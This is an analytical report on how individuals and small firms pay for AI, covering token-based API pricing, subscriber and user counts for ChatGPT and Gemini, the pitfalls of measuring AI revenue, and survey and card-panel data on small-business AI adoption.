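# Spending on AI by individuals and small firms, and what pay-as-you-go API markets show about demand

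## How do people pay for AI, and how is the spending counted?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or working computer code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train these models and sell access to them. Large enterprises mostly buy through negotiated contracts. Individuals, software developers and small firms buy at posted prices, often with a credit card, and the revenue from these purchases is called bottom-up revenue. Economists and investors watch it because small buyers can stop paying from one month to the next, so their spending is fairly direct evidence that they find the product useful. They also watch it because technology companies have committed very large sums to data centers, which AI revenue will have to repay.

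Sellers measure the use of a model in tokens. A token is a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's public price guide, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. At that rate, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper perhaps 125,000. The text a buyer sends is input, and the text the model generates is output. Inference is running a trained model to generate output from input. Training, which produces the model, is a separate, earlier expense. People who type into a chat window don't see this accounting. Programs use a model through an API (application programming interface). The program sends a request over the internet and receives the model's reply, and the seller charges the account by the token.

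Many of the best-known models are closed, meaning that only the developer and its chosen partners can run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so any company with suitable computers can host the model and sell access to it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2025 study of the API market by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, found more than 20 companies selling access to some open-weight models. Competition among that many sellers tends to push prices down.

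An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. It might open a file, change a line, run a test, read the error message and try again. At each step, the program typically sends the model the whole record of the job so far. Agents therefore use far more tokens than people chatting with a model, and most of those tokens repeat text sent in earlier steps.

### Ways of buying, and who gets the money

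The cheapest way to use a model is the free tier of a chat app, where the seller covers the cost of inference in the hope of later revenue from subscriptions or advertising. A flat subscription, often about $20 a month for an individual, buys more use or better models up to some limit. With metered, or pay-as-you-go, API access, the buyer pays posted prices for the tokens used and no monthly fee. Many people also pay a third party, such as the maker of a coding assistant, that buys model access through an API and resells it inside its own product.

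These arrangements differ in who bears the cost of heavy use. Under a subscription, the seller covers the cost of an extra million tokens, while under metered pricing the user pays for every token. A third-party tool that charges a flat fee but buys by the token may lose money on its heaviest users. Demirer and colleagues mention that firms can also pay for software licensed by the seat, consulting, and the training or adaptation of models, though they regard API access as the most common route for enterprises.

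The money a user spends on AI passes through a chain of suppliers. The user pays the company that makes an application. That company buys tokens from a model developer, either directly or through an aggregator, a marketplace such as OpenRouter that sells many developers' models through one API and one account. The developer rents computers from a cloud company, which buys chips from a chip maker such as Nvidia. Some companies play several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications.

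The company that develops a model does not always bill the customer for it. Anthropic sells its Claude models on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists the same standard prices on all four, but on some of them the cloud company sends the invoice. Amazon also bills customers who use OpenAI models on its Bedrock service. Even when Anthropic runs the service itself and sells it through Amazon's marketplace, the charge appears on the customer's Amazon bill as a single line in "Claude Consumption Units" at one cent each. This makes AI spending harder to count, because a purchase of AI then looks like part of a general cloud bill.

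### Reading a metered bill

Demirer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of tokens that sellers meter: input, output, reasoning and cached. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, five times as much on Anthropic's price list, because a model can process a prompt in a single pass but has to generate its answer one token at a time.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates to work through a problem before and between the parts of its answer. Buyers usually cannot read them but still pay for them. OpenAI bills them as output, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the visible answer makes up about one token in seven. A request that reaches its token limit while the model is still reasoning can cost money without returning an answer.

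Caching can lower the buyer's bill when successive requests begin with the same text, because the seller can store that text in processed form and skip the repeated work. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes. Each time a later request reuses the text, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for it on most models, and a twentieth or a fortieth on some of the newest.

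At the end of August 2026, Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced model, were $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a job uses 2 million input tokens, 1.8 million of them cached, and 50,000 output tokens.

| | Tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
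| Repeated input | 1,800,000 | $0.54 | $5.40 |
| Output | 50,000 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Total | 2,050,000 | $1.89 | $6.75 |

Anthropic's surcharge for storing the new input would add 15 cents to the first total. An agent naturally produces these proportions of new and repeated input because it resends earlier material at each step. If it takes 19 steps and adds 10,500 tokens at each, it sends 10,500 tokens the first time, 21,000 the second and almost 200,000 the last. That comes to about 2 million tokens, of which only a tenth are new.

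The blended price is total spending divided by total tokens. In this example, it is 92 cents per million tokens with caching and $3.29 without, at the same list prices. A fall in the blended price is therefore weak evidence of a price cut, because buyers can also lower it by caching more or switching to a cheaper model.

List prices vary in other ways too. For a million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $20 at normal speed, $10 if the buyer can wait for batch processing, and $40 in fast mode. Requests that must stay in American data centers cost 10% more, and each web search adds a cent. High-volume customers can negotiate unpublished discounts.

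### Users, payers, tokens and dollars

Announcements about AI growth may refer to users, payers, tokens, dollars or run-rate revenue, and any of these can rise while another stays the same. For example, a seller might have 1,000 monthly users, 50 of whom pay $20 a month, for monthly revenue of $1,000. If another 1,000 people try the free version, the number of users doubles but revenue doesn't change. If the 50 subscribers start using agents and use ten times as many tokens within their plan's limits, the seller's costs rise but revenue still doesn't change. If the seller instead introduces a $10 plan that attracts 50 new subscribers, and the original 50 switch to it, the number of payers doubles while revenue stays at $1,000. If ten of the original subscribers instead upgrade to a $200 plan, revenue rises to $2,800 with no change in the number of users or payers.

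Use of Google's Gemini chat app has grown faster than its number of users. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the app went from 400 million monthly users to more than 900 million in a year, while daily requests grew more than sevenfold. By October the app had passed 1 billion users, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. These figures don't show how many users pay. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, put Google's paid subscriptions at 350 million, but YouTube and the Google One storage plans drove that number, so it doesn't count the people who pay for AI.

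A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of spending because some tokens cost much more than others. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models account for 19 percent of enterprises' tokens but 4 percent of the spending. These shares imply that the average open-weight token costs less than a fifth as much as the average closed one. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, cites them as a sign that cheap and expensive tokens are nearly separate markets. Because open-weight models receive so little of the spending, one of them could double its volume and hardly change the industry's revenue.

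Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent period, usually a month but sometimes a quarter, scaled up to a year. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, which gives a run-rate of about $123 billion. That was more than double the figure for the same quarter a year before. When revenue grows this fast, the run-rate is well above what a company has actually collected over any twelve months. If sales grow 10 percent a month, revenue over the past twelve months is only about 7.5 times the latest month's sales, and the run-rate exceeds it by 60 percent. The run-rate may still be too low as a forecast. But pay-as-you-go customers haven't committed to any future spending, so a run-rate based on their purchases assumes they will come back. When growth stops, the run-rate levels off at once, while revenue over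 the past twelve months keeps rising for most of another year.

### Google's token totals

The best-known token counts are Google's. The company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and roughly 480 trillion a year later. Google (2025) then gave monthly totals of 980 trillion in July 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion in October. By May 2026 the total was over 3.2 quadrillion, some 330 times the May 2024 figure. Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption. That must be roughly right for growth this steep, since people and programs are plainly using the models much more. But the series is a poor measure of how much more they use them, or of what anyone would pay. The total doubled in about two months in mid-2025, which is hard to explain by any plausible growth in the number of users.

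One problem with Google's token totals is that they cover all its products, including the AI summaries that 2.5 billion people a month see in its search engine without paying. In May 2026 Google's model APIs were processing about 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 820 trillion a month, which is roughly a quarter of the total. Google's staff were also using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in internal programming tools, and Pichai did not specify whether the monthly total includes these.

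The API figures are closer to what customers buy. Dubach's compilation gives 7 billion tokens a minute for the third quarter of 2025. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, gives 16 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and 22 billion for the second, and Rijo gives nearly 32 billion for the third. Over those twelve months, API tokens grew about 4.6-fold, while Google Cloud's revenue grew slightly more than twofold. The comparison is loose because the cloud division also sells storage, computing and office software, but it shows that a revenue estimate based only on token growth could be far off.

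The amount of text in a token also varies. Each model has a tokenizer, a set of rules for cutting text into tokens, and developers change these rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026, it warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, checked this using more than a million OpenRouter requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6. Measured against OpenRouter's own count, which treats every four ordinary characters as one token for any model, the new version produced 32 to 45 percent more tokens for equivalent text. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, built a tool that counts the same text under both models and found that one set of standing instructions came to about 1.46 times as many tokens under Opus 4.7.

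Anthropic had left the price per token unchanged, but Summerville calculated that equivalent work cost 12 to 27 percent more for all but the shortest prompts. The cost rose by less than the token count because many of the extra tokens were in cached text, which was billed at a tenth of the price. On very short prompts, the new model wrote much shorter answers and costs fell slightly. In the token statistics, a customer who switched versions and did exactly the same work would have appeared to increase their use by a third or more.

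Reasoning has an even larger effect. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its standard set of tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the model used 218 million output tokens at the highest effort setting and, Dubach notes, about a tenth of that at low effort. Rereading also inflates the count. In the billing example above, 1.8 million of the 2.05 million tokens are repeats. Google's monthly totals don't separate new, cached and reasoning tokens, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the growth comes from more work and how much from longer reasoning and agents rereading the same text.

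### Counting the same money twice

Measuring spending in dollars avoids most of these problems, but it can count the same money more than once. Suppose a firm pays $20 for a coding tool. The tool's maker pays a model developer $12 for tokens, and the developer pays a cloud company $7 to run the model. All three sellers can truthfully report AI revenue, and their reports add up to $39, even though only $20 came from outside the industry.

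Counting only the final sale gives the right total. So does adding up what each company keeps after paying its supplier: $8 for the tool's maker, $5 for the developer and $7 for the cloud company, which again makes $20. Both methods need information about payments between companies, which the companies seldom publish. Chip sales complicate the sum further because the cloud company buys its chips in advance, as capital expenditure, and the chip maker books the revenue long before the cloud company has received enough $7 payments to cover the purchase.

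The $20 is the right figure for measuring demand, because it is what the firm was willing to pay for AI. But the cloud company has only the $7 to pay for its data center. Comparing final spending on AI applications with the cost of data centers therefore overstates the money available to cover that cost, because $13 stays with the companies in between.

Token counts can contain the same mistake. If the tool's maker buys a Google model through an aggregator, both the aggregator and Google may include those tokens in their totals.

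### Four kinds of evidence

In *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of the data on companies and AI, Babina (2026) argues that datasets can lead to different conclusions because they capture different things. Most of the evidence on small buyers falls into four kinds.

| Evidence | What it records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What people or managers answer about using AI and paying for it | Exact sums and token counts; use that respondents forget, conceal or do not recognize as AI |
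| Card panels (datasets of card, bank or bill payments) | Payments to sellers that the analyst can identify as AI companies | Free use; AI inside a cloud bill or another product; what the buyer does with it |
| Marketplace logs | Tokens, models and prices on one marketplace | Subscriptions; direct purchases from developers; often the final user |
| Company accounts | Revenue and costs of a whole company or division | The split between small buyers and large contracts; overlap with other companies' revenue |

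The $20 coding tool would appear differently in each source. A survey would count the firm as a user of AI if the respondent knew about the tool. A card panel would show a $20 payment to the tool's maker, regardless of which developer's model the tool used. A marketplace log would include the tokens only if the tool's maker had bought them on that marketplace, and it would list the tool, not the firm, as the customer. The $12 and the $7 would be included in the accounts of the developer and the cloud company, combined with their other sales.

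## How many individuals use AI, and how many pay?

More than a billion people now use an AI chat app regularly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), an account of the company's developer conference, reported that its chat app, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Someone who opens an app once in a month is included in the monthly count but missing from most of the weekly ones. ChatGPT must therefore have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, and Gemini probably has well under a billion weekly users. Adding the two totals would double-count the many people who use both apps.

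Forecasts for the United States give a rough idea of the difference between weekly and monthly use. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30 percent of American internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 21.8 percent will use Gemini. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes higher forecasts from the same firm, 36.6 and 27.4 percent, without specifying a time period. If those are monthly, about four in five monthly users use the service in a given week. Applying that ratio worldwide would give Gemini some 800 million weekly users, but this is only a guess. Both articles also give the same 5.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude, so at least one may have the period wrong.

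| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | |
| March 2025 | 500 million | |
| May 2025 | | 400 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million (fourth quarter of 2025) |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 950 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |

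The ChatGPT figures all come from OpenAI, but are taken here from secondary sources. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) is the source for 2023, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) for August 2024, and *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* (Digital Watch) for the rest of 2025. Rijo compiled most of the Gemini series from Alphabet's quarterly results.

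Growth at ChatGPT slowed sharply in early 2026. 문 reports that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, but took five months to grow from 900 million to a billion. It then added 200 million in two months. One possible cause of the faster growth is a change to the free version. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026) reports that on August 10 OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats and gave free users a better default model. The September announcement also referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which might include people who use OpenAI's other products, although press reports in December attributed the same number to ChatGPT alone.

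### Plans and payers

ChatGPT's paid plans now range from $8 a month, with advertising, to $500. The standard plan, Plus, still cost $20 in December 2026 (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*). OpenAI also sells a $200 plan and introduced the $500 plan in September. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) puts the $500 plan's allowance at 25 times that of Plus. Since it also costs 25 times as much, subscribers get no volume discount, though they do get a faster mode. Claude's plans are priced similarly, with Pro at $20 and Max at $100 to $200 (inter.capital, *Meet the father of Claude*). Google launched its AI Pro and Ultra plans in May 2025 at $19.99 and $249.99.

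The number of people paying for ChatGPT grew by about 70 percent in the nine months to December 2026. OpenAI told reporters on December 2 that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Its February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone*, gave 50 million subscribers and a separate count of more than 9 million paying business users, for a total of about 59 million. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* (Kowalski 2026) points out that the December figure includes business plans and the 50 million does not. Several headlines that reported a doubling did not account for this difference.

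| Date | Weekly users | Payers | Who is in the count | Payers as a share of weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | 700 million | 35 million | Paying subscribers | 5.0% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | Consumers | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 59 million | Consumers and business users | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | Consumers and business users | 8.3% |

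The 35 million figure is the least reliable one here because it comes from mr-branding's *OpenAI Reports 900M Weekly ChatGPT Users, 50M Subscribers, 9M Paying Business Users* (2026), a blog post that relies on an earlier report by the news site The Information. 数码速览 seems to have calculated its 5 percent figure for August 2026 by dividing February's subscribers by July's users, so it isn't evidence that the share had fallen back.

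OpenAI has not disclosed how the 100 million paying subscribers divide between consumers and businesses (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). If the share of consumers who pay had stayed at February's 5.6 percent, 67 million of the subscribers would be consumers and 33 million would be business users, nearly four times as many business users as in February. If business users grew more slowly than that, the share of consumers who pay rose. For example, if business users doubled to 18 million, 82 million consumers pay, or 6.8 percent of weekly users.

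Even so, OpenAI had hoped for more. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*, reported that the company forecast 122 million consumer subscribers, driven mostly by its $8 plan. The December total of just over 100 million subscribers, which includes businesses, suggests that the company was still some way short.

Google's October results gave neither the number of paid AI subscribers nor the Gemini app's revenue, according to Rijo. Anthropic's revenue can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the number of paid Claude subscribers. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and Emarketer attributes 80 percent of its business to enterprises. The remaining fifth is about $540 million a month, which would be 27 million subscribers if it all came from $20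 subscriptions. The true number is probably much lower, since some individuals pay $100 or $200 a month and some of the money may not come from subscriptions.

### Revenue per user and per payer

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026) that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, or about $1.67 billion a month. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase AI* (spring 2026) put the enterprise share at more than 40 percent, which leaves roughly $1 billion a month from consumers. That is about $20 for each of February's 50 million consumer subscribers, or $1.11 for each of 900 million weekly users. The inputs are up to three months apart, and all four are lower bounds, but the estimate is at least plausible because $20 is also the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus.

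There is no equally good revenue figure for December, and OpenAI doesn't publish spending by plan. The table below uses list prices to give a range, treating all 100 million payers as if they paid consumer prices.

| Average monthly price | Monthly revenue from 100 million payers | Per weekly user (1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (everyone on Plus) | $2.0 billion | $1.67 |
| $14 (half on Plus, half on the $8 plan) | $1.4 billion | $1.17 |
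| $8 (everyone on the cheap plan) | $0.8 billion | $0.67 |

Revenue therefore depends as much on the mix of plans as on the number of subscribers. February's 50 million subscribers would bring in $1 billion a month if they all paid $20. If OpenAI had reached its forecast of 122 million subscribers with nearly all of them on the $8 plan, it would have earned about the same. A million people on the $200 plan bring in as much as 25 million on the $8 plan.

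### Evidence from outside the companies

Household surveys confirm that use is widespread, though the best ones are more than a year old. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults in February and March 2025, 34 percent said they had ever used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. Among those under 30, the share was 58 percent. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a recurring survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, and found that about 55 percent had used generative AI by August 2025, up from about 45 percent a year earlier. Their figure is higher than Pew's mainly because they asked about every AI product and left out older people. Neither survey measures weekly use of one app, so they can't be used to check OpenAI's count directly.

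Surveys are less useful for measuring how many people pay. Menlo Ventures estimated in mid-2025 that 1.8 billion people had used AI and that consumers were spending $12 billion a year on it. At $20 a month, that would pay for 50 million subscriptions, enough for about 3 percent of those users. This is lower than ChatGPT's 5 percent at the time, as expected, because the 1.8 billion includes people who tried a chatbot once.

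App-store data record actual payments but miss most of them. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people spent $1.35 billion in ChatGPT's mobile app from January to July 2025, an average of $193 million a month. If 35 million subscribers were paying $20 each in July, total spending was about $700 million a month, and just over a quarter of it went through the app stores. The rest presumably went through OpenAI's website. App-store data alone could also make a shift from web to mobile billing look like growth.

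Card panels have the opposite gap, because a subscription bought through an iPhone shows up as a payment to Apple. Their results also depend on where the cardholders live. In October 2025, Deutsche Bank's researchers reported that spending on ChatGPT in the largest European economies had been flat since May. But the number of subscribers worldwide rose from 35 million to 50 million between July and February, and OpenAI described growth as accelerating at the start of 2026. Some commentators took the European figures as a sign that consumer demand had peaked, but Europe may have stalled while other countries kept growing.

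None of these totals shows how long subscribers stay. The increase of 15 million between July 2025 and February 2026 is a net figure. If 5 percent of subscribers had cancelled each month, about 15 million would have left over the seven months, and OpenAI would have needed about 30 million new or returning subscribers to reach its February total. With no cancellations, it would have needed 15 million. February revenue would be the same in both cases, but with cancellations, maintaining it would depend on continually replacing the subscribers who leave.

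The best evidence on cancellations covers smaller sellers. RevenueCat, a company that manages subscriptions for mobile apps, reported in 2026 that AI apps kept about 21 percent of their annual subscribers after a year, against about 31 percent for other apps. Many of those AI apps are photo editors or add little to another company's model, and people may buy them for a single task. I would be wary of applying the number to ChatGPT or Claude, but it suggests that people who first pay for AI are often just trying it out.

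### What people use it for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of consumer use. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to its records. The study covers the free, Plus and Pro plans from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. To analyze content, the researchers sampled messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the messages by topic and purpose, so no researcher had to read them.

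ChatGPT messages rose from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million, but messages unrelated to work grew faster, and their share of the total rose from 53 percent to 73 percent. Nearly 80 percent of conversations fell under practical guidance, looking for information, or writing, while programming made up only about 4 percent.

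The study left out business plans, where most messages are presumably about work, and developers who reach the models through an API. It also predates most people's use of agents. By OpenAI's own figures, its coding agent Codex grew from about half a million weekly users or fewer at the start of 2026 to 1.6 million by late February and more than 2 million that spring. In December OpenAI extended Dots, an agent that keeps working on tasks in the background, to everyone on the $20 plan (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Message counts are a poor measure of this kind of use, since one request can set off hours of activity.

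Newer data also show that people divide their use among more apps. Comscore, a firm that measures online audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70 percent in January 2026 to 50 percent in June, while Gemini's rose from 17 to 30 percent. Rijo notes that Comscore did not publish its panel size or a margin of error, but a 20-point fall is hard to attribute to noise. ChatGPT may still have received as many prompts as before if the total grew.

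### The value that users don't pay for

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20, the surplus is $10. If they use a free version that is worth $30 to them, the surplus is $30. For a product with a billion free users, the surplus can be many times the revenue.

Economists can't infer the value of a free product from its price, so they run choice experiments. They offer each participant a choice between keeping a service for the next month and giving it up for a stated sum, which varies between participants. The share who take the money rises from almost no one at $5 to almost everyone at $500. This gives researchers a demand curve, from which they can calculate what access is worth to the typical user. To discourage unrealistic answers, researchers sometimes carry out a few of the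 choices for real. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) did this with Facebook in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, and found a median value of about $48 a month.

Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) applied the method to generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. American users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Multiplying that by about 82 million adult users and twelve months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024.

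That is far more than the $1.11 a month that OpenAI was collecting per weekly user in early 2026, even allowing for the difference between Americans and users worldwide. But the gap overstates what sellers could still collect. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The experiment also asked about giving up all generative AI, whereas a subscriber chooses one product among several. What a company can charge for a paid plan depends on how much better the plan is than the best free alternative. Suppose a student values ChatGPT Plus at $60 a month and the free version at $50. The upgrade is worth $10 a month to her, so she might pay $8 for it but won't pay $20. At $20 she stays on the free version and gets $50 a month of value that no company records as revenue.

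### Weak demand, or a good free product?

About eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users don't pay. Some investors see this as a sign of weak demand, because they think people will play with a chatbot while it is free but don't value it much. It could also mean that users value ChatGPT highly and find the free version good enough.

ChatGPT usage favors the second reading. Messages from consumer accounts grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, while weekly users grew about three and a half times between August 2024 and August 2025. The average user was therefore sending considerably more messages, which suggests that people were not tiring of a novelty. The $98 valuation also favors this reading, with the reservations above.

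But high use is weak evidence of what people would pay for an upgrade. Changes to the free versions are more informative. OpenAI removed the chat limits from its free version in August, and if the free product was holding back sales, the company should have lost subscribers. By December it had more than ever. That increase is hard to interpret because much else had changed: the $8 plan was available, the new total included business users, and the paid plans had added agents that free users couldn't get. OpenAI may have given away ordinary chat because it had something else to sell.

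Google, by contrast, cut back its free version. Rijo reports that from October 9, people with free Gemini accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had before. If many people were happy with the free version but would pay rather than lose it, Google's subscriptions should have jumped. If they cared little, they would have kept using the lighter model or left. And some who cared a great deal would have switched to ChatGPT, which had just improved its free version. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a count of Gemini's paying users. Switching to a rival would be a problem for sellers, because it would mean that strong demand for AI doesn't give any single company much power to charge for it.

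Income also affects how many people pay. Emarketer's forecast of 30 percent of American internet users works out at around 90 million people, so more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users probably live outside the United States. For many of them, $20 a month is a large sum, and a cheaper plan or advertising may be the only way for OpenAI to earn anything from them. The share of users who pay could therefore be much higher in rich countries than it is worldwide, though OpenAI has published no breakdown that would show this.

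## How many small firms pay for AI, and how much?

Between about a fifth and a half of small American firms pay for AI, depending on the data source. The highest estimates come from Ramp, which supplies businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software. Its monthly AI index covers more than 85,000 American firms. Ramp identifies AI purchases from merchants' names and the individual lines on receipts and bills, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which it paid for an AI product or service. A firm with one $20 subscription therefore counts the same as a firm that spends a million dollars on tokens.

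| Month | Share of firms on Ramp that paid for AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35% |
| November 2025 | 45% |
| December 2025 | 46.6% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% |
| July 2026 | 56% |
| August 2026 | 55.2% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% |

The index has risen quickly but not steadily. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025 among firms of any size. Adoption then rose 1.6 points in December, which Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributed to more chat subscriptions and API spending with OpenAI. In March it passed 50 percent for the first time, up from 35 percent a year earlier, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). In October, the latest month available, it was 56.8 percent, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ramp's lead economist,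 Kharazian (2026). That is only about a point above the July figure reported by the technology news site TechInformed (2026), so growth has slowed since the summer.

In June 2026 Ramp changed its method to capture more of what large companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, as Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, and for OpenAI the difference could be several percentage points. In March, 35.2 percent of firms on Ramp paid OpenAI. The first release under the new method put the share at 39.5 percent, which Ramp described as almost unchanged from the month before, so much of the apparent gain probably came from payments that Ramp had previously missed. The new method seems to have changed the overall rate less. Ramp's current series implies 43.8 percent for September 2025, close to the 45 percent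 it originally published for November.

Small firms are less likely to pay for AI than larger ones. In September 2026, 50.0 percent of small firms on Ramp paid for it, compared with 62.5 percent of medium-sized firms and 65.7 percent of large firms. Ramp's spring report defined small firms as those with 1 to 24 employees, medium-sized firms as those with 25 to 99, and large firms as those with 100 or more. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the differences between industries are wider. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 79.9 percent of firms on Ramp paid for AI in September, compared with 33.0 percent in accommodation and food services.

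Many firms pay more than one AI seller. In October, 44.8 percent of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Since 56.8 percent paid any AI seller, at least 28.6 percent paid both.

### The official survey

The U.S. Census Bureau asks employers about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each firm receives the questions every twelve weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025.

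The latest official rate of AI use is 25.0 percent, for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied. They measure use in the previous two weeks, whether or not the firm paid for it.

The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services." In interviews, some respondents said no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. When the Bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions," the share of businesses reporting AI use went from about 10 percent to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). If a chart joins the two series, the jump between them reflects the new wording rather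 than a surge in adoption.

The more recent change followed an executive order. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether the new term would affect the answers. So far it has made little visible difference. The rate fell from 24.6 percent to 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and recovered in the next.

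Willison also averaged the last six surveys before that change, up to October 4, for each size of firm:

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use rises with firm size only above about 20 employees, and the very smallest firms are slightly more likely to use it than those in the next two size groups. One reason may be that young firms tend to be both small and keen users of AI. Use among the smallest firms has also risen lately, although the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December and May, when less than 20 percent of those with one to four employees used AI.

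### Why 50.4 percent and 18.9 percent?

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) shows its own figure for March, 50.4 percent, on the same chart as the government's 18.9 percent. Ramp counts firms that pay for AI, while the Census Bureau counts firms that use it, including those that use only free tools. Since firms that pay for AI presumably use it, the Census figure should be the higher one. Ramp's window is a month rather than two weeks, which would add some occasional buyers, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Either Ramp's customers are unusual, or many firms that use AI tell the Bureau that they don't.

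Ramp acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses, and 80 percent of those with venture capital backing paid for AI in March. A panel with too many technology firms will show a higher rate than the economy as a whole, even if the data for each firm are correct. The example below uses Ramp's March rates for four industries, with invented numbers of firms.

| Industry | Share paying | Firms in the panel | Payers in the panel | Firms in a typical 100 | Payers in a typical 100 |
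|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 40 | 30.8 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Retail | 44% | 20 | 8.8 | 30 | 13.2 |
| Construction | 35% | 20 | 7.0 | 30 | 10.5 |
| Accommodation and food | 28% | 20 | 5.6 | 30 | 8.4 |
| Total | | 100 | 52.2 | 100 | 39.8 |

Correcting the mix of industries lowers the rate from 52 percent to 40 percent. But no mix of these industries could bring it down to 18.9 percent, because the lowest rate among them, in accommodation and food, is 28 percent. Correcting for firm size would lower the rate less, since a panel made up entirely of Ramp's small firms would still have shown 50 percent in September.

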